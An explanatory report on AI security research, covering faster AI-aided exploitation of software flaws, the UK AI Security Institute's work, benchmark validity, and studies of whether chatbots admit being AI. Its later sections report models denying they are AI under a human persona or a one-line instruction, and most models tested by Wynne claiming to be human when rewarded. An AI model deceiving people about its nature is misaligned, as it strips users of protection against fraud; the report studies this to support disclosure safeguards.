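The count of exploited flaws for 2026 will rise, because attackers may exploit a flaw months or years after its publication. The total of recorded flaws has also grown partly because more organisations may now register them, so Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the total. Exploitation also became faster even where its volume did not change. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from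 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

Google's figures point to a sharper change. Its researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). They thought attackers might be using AI to study published fixes and quickly turn known flaws into attacks. In one case, a security firm's AI agent found a flaw in remote-access software. Within four days of its disclosure, one group was exploiting it, and five more joined within the week.

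In Google's account, the danger comes from attackers who read the defenders' announcements faster than the defenders' customers can install the fixes. If this is the start of an inflection point, it differs somewhat from the one the 2024 team anticipated, in which AI would write sophisticated malicious software by itself.

### Whether there is time to wait

An agency that waits for evidence of adoption may get it too late. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Doubling every 4.7 months means capability grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the earlier rate. An agency that spent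 a year confirming that criminals had adopted one generation of models would therefore be preparing for an outdated generation.

Criminals can run openly available models on their own machines, where no company sees what they do, and this secrecy makes the delay worse. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believe it is no longer possible to keep powerful offensive capabilities in good hands. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the AI policy think tank IAPS calls on policymakers to treat the trajectory of capabilities itself as a national security risk that requires urgent action.

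Gausen and her co-authors named inflection points in advance so that the security services could look for early signs of an attack rather than wait for harm. These signs include a group recruiting people with AI skills or testing a model on a small job. If agencies relied on capability tests alone, they would also face alarms about nearly every new model, and they can't respond to all of them with equal force.

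The strength of this argument depends on the domain. Software flaws produce thousands of cases a year, so an agency can watch a trend develop, and faster repairs are useful whether or not attackers adopt AI. With a weapon capable of mass casualties, the first clear evidence of adoption might be the attack itself, so the case for acting on capability alone, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview, is much stronger.

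## Work with the UK AI Security Institute and on the validity of AI tests

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI and inform policy. It took its current name in 2025 and began to focus more on security, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). AISI also tries to make models misbehave. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax.

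The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists Gausen among more than 60 contributors to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, without describing their individual contributions. A March 2026 paper is better evidence of her link to AISI because it gives the institute as her affiliation and includes a contact address at its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither the Trends Report nor her 2026 papers give her job title, team or starting date. AISI files one of those papers under "Human Influence", its research area on the use of AI to manipulate people, but this category describes the paper's subject and not necessarily her post.

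### What a test score means

The 2024 CETaS paper argued that governments need to study malicious actors as well as test models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests measure what they are supposed to. Gausen is fifteenth of the paper's 42 authors, who came from 14 institutions, including AISI.

The paper is about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare AI models. A benchmark has high construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers try to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. A language model's "reasoning" cannot be observed directly either.

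Suppose a benchmark for legal reasoning has 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Model A can't reason about law, but 60 of the questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It guesses the other 40, gets about 10 right and scores about 70. Model B has never seen the questions. It works out 50 of them, guesses the rest and scores about 62. A law firm choosing by score would pick the wrong model. If the examiners changed the facts in every question so that the memorised answers no longer applied, Model A would fall to about 25 and Model B would stay at about 62.

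Something like this has probably happened with GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that the original questions had leaked into training data.

A model's score can be misleading even if the model hasn't memorised the answers. AIME is an American maths exam that students take without a calculator, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on it may still struggle with larger numbers.

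### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models, then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts in the two fields read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

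The reviewers answered the same questions about each paper: how it defined the ability being tested, where the tasks came from, how it scored the answers and what it concluded. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The table shows how common some of these weaknesses were.

| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84.0% |
| No evidence that the benchmark is valid | 46.6% |
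| Some or all data reused from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Some or all tasks chosen because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| No definition of the ability tested | 21.8% |

The missing statistics matter most when models' scores are close. If one model gets 81% on a 200-question test and another gets 78%, the gap is six questions, which could easily be due to chance. Even when benchmarks defined what they measured, nearly half of the definitions described abilities whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

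These percentages are approximate. A second reviewer checked a random sample of 46 papers, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that AI companies release without peer review. But the largest figure, for missing statistics, is too high to be explained by disagreements between reviewers.

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

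1. Define the ability being measured.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else. A maths test should not fail a model for laying out its answer wrongly.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for questions to leak into training data, for example by keeping some of them secret.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
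7. Analyse the mistakes models make, to see whether they come from lacking the ability or from something else.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

They applied these to GSM8K and judged it a generally valid test of school maths. They were more cautious about using it as evidence of general logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension and nobody had separated the two skills.

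A benchmark developer could object that models improve so quickly that a test may be too easy by the time anyone has validated it. Bean and colleagues accept part of this. They don't expect every benchmark to meet every recommendation, and they acknowledge that even calculating confidence intervals can be too expensive. They ask developers to explain what they skipped, so that users can judge the result. They also point out that a small, carefully chosen set of questions can be more valid and cheaper to run than a large one.

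This answers the objection for the easier recommendations, such as writing a definition, but less well for comparisons with real-world performance, which remain slow. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies statistics to scores from many benchmarks. If several tests measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and scores on these tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of unrelated abilities.

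Bean and Kearns report in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* that one of the paper's academic reviewers called the recommendations "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". That is a fair comment on their originality, but if the practices are well known, the 84% of benchmarks without statistics are harder to excuse.

### How AI affects people, in the Trends Report

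Much of the Trends Report is about what models can do, but one chapter covers their effects on people and society, using surveys and experiments with people as well as model scores. The 2023 CETaS team had wanted the new institute to test AI in its social setting.

- **Politics:** AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In an experiment, people who used AI learned about as much as people who searched the internet themselves, and both groups came to believe less misinformation.
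- **Persuasion:** larger models changed people's political attitudes more in conversation, and training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.
- **Emotional support:** in a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.
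- **Finance:** AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI models to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new ones let a model carry out actions such as transferring cryptocurrency, instead of only reading data.

The first two findings are compatible because the models were used differently. In the studies showing that models can persuade people, researchers told the model to change someone's mind, whereas in the experiment where models did not leave people misinformed, people were looking for information. The second finding therefore applies to ordinary use and is little evidence about a chatbot that a campaign has set up to win votes. AISI also notes that other studies have found AI increasing belief in misinformation.

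AISI also studied emotional support by looking at a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a companion app. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number, and many users described anxiety or lost sleep. This shows that some people depend heavily on these systems, but it is a poor guide to how many, because people who were not bothered had no reason to post.

In updates published in 2026, AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The survey figures above describe 2024 and 2025, and AISI calls the report's results a snapshot.

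### Whether an AI admits to being one

Gausen's two 2026 papers with AISI are about the narrower question of whether a chatbot tells the truth when someone asks if it is human. She is joint first author of both with Sarenne Wallbridge.

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that every conversational AI should say that it is an AI when a user asks directly. Laws such as the EU AI Act already require services to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but give little guidance on how to do this during a conversation. A label on a website doesn't help someone on the phone, and a fraudster can leave it out. Hidden watermarks in AI-generated speech are hard to check during a live call. If the model answers honestly, users can find out by asking.

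The proposal allows role-play. A companion app can answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a role the system can play, but it cannot truthfully answer yes to "Are you a human?". Gausen and colleagues considered a universal safe word that would make any AI identify itself. They rejected it because people would have to know the word, and attackers would know exactly which response to remove.

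They then tested six models on 20 ways of asking the question, under 35 different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). With ten repeats, this came to 7,000 text conversations per model. When the prompt only told the model to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. Giving the model a human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the rate to under 50% for most models. When the prompt also told the model not to say it was AI, every model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time in text.

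The persona result is the more worrying one in everyday use, because a company could give its customer service bot a name and a personality without meaning to deceive anyone and still end up with a bot that claims to be human.

This first test used only single questions in English, written by the researchers. By the standards of *Measuring what Matters*, they may not represent what people really ask. For *RealityTest* (June 2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues collected 3,152 questions from 784 people in 49 countries, typed or spoken in five languages. Each person read or heard a conversation, then gave the reply they would use to find out whether the other side was human.

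Only 31% asked directly whether the speaker was an AI. Others asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?") or suggested something difficult for an AI, such as a video call. People were less direct in dating conversations, perhaps because the question would insult a real person. In 37% of cases the reply did not explicitly test for AI, although some of these people had misunderstood the instructions.

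The team put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% for text and from 10% to 57% for speech. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate for text, while OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, with 26% against 18% for text and 37% against 10% for speech. A benchmark with a few similar questions could therefore rank the models differently from one with many.

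The scores cover only direct questions, so 92% does not mean that 92% of suspicious users would learn the truth. Someone who asks "Are you married?" may get an answer in character, and the researchers think it is less clear what a model should say in that case.

A one-sentence instruction never to admit being AI reduced disclosure by the best-performing models to between 3% and 27%, according to the AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* summary. Models may deny being AI even without such an instruction. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models and found that seven claimed to be human by default when the task rewarded it.

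This weakens the case for disclosure as a protection against fraud, at least for now. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can't help people who never think to ask, such as a parent who hears a cloned voice of their child demanding a ransom. They reply that it still forces criminals to either risk being asked or work to suppress the answer, though a single sentence was enough to suppress it in the models they tested. They recommend training models to keep disclosing regardless of the system prompt, and adding filters that catch evasive answers. Those measures could make deception harder with models that companies run on their own servers. They would offer weaker protection with open-weight models, because users can remove those models' safeguards quickly and cheaply, as the Trends Report notes.
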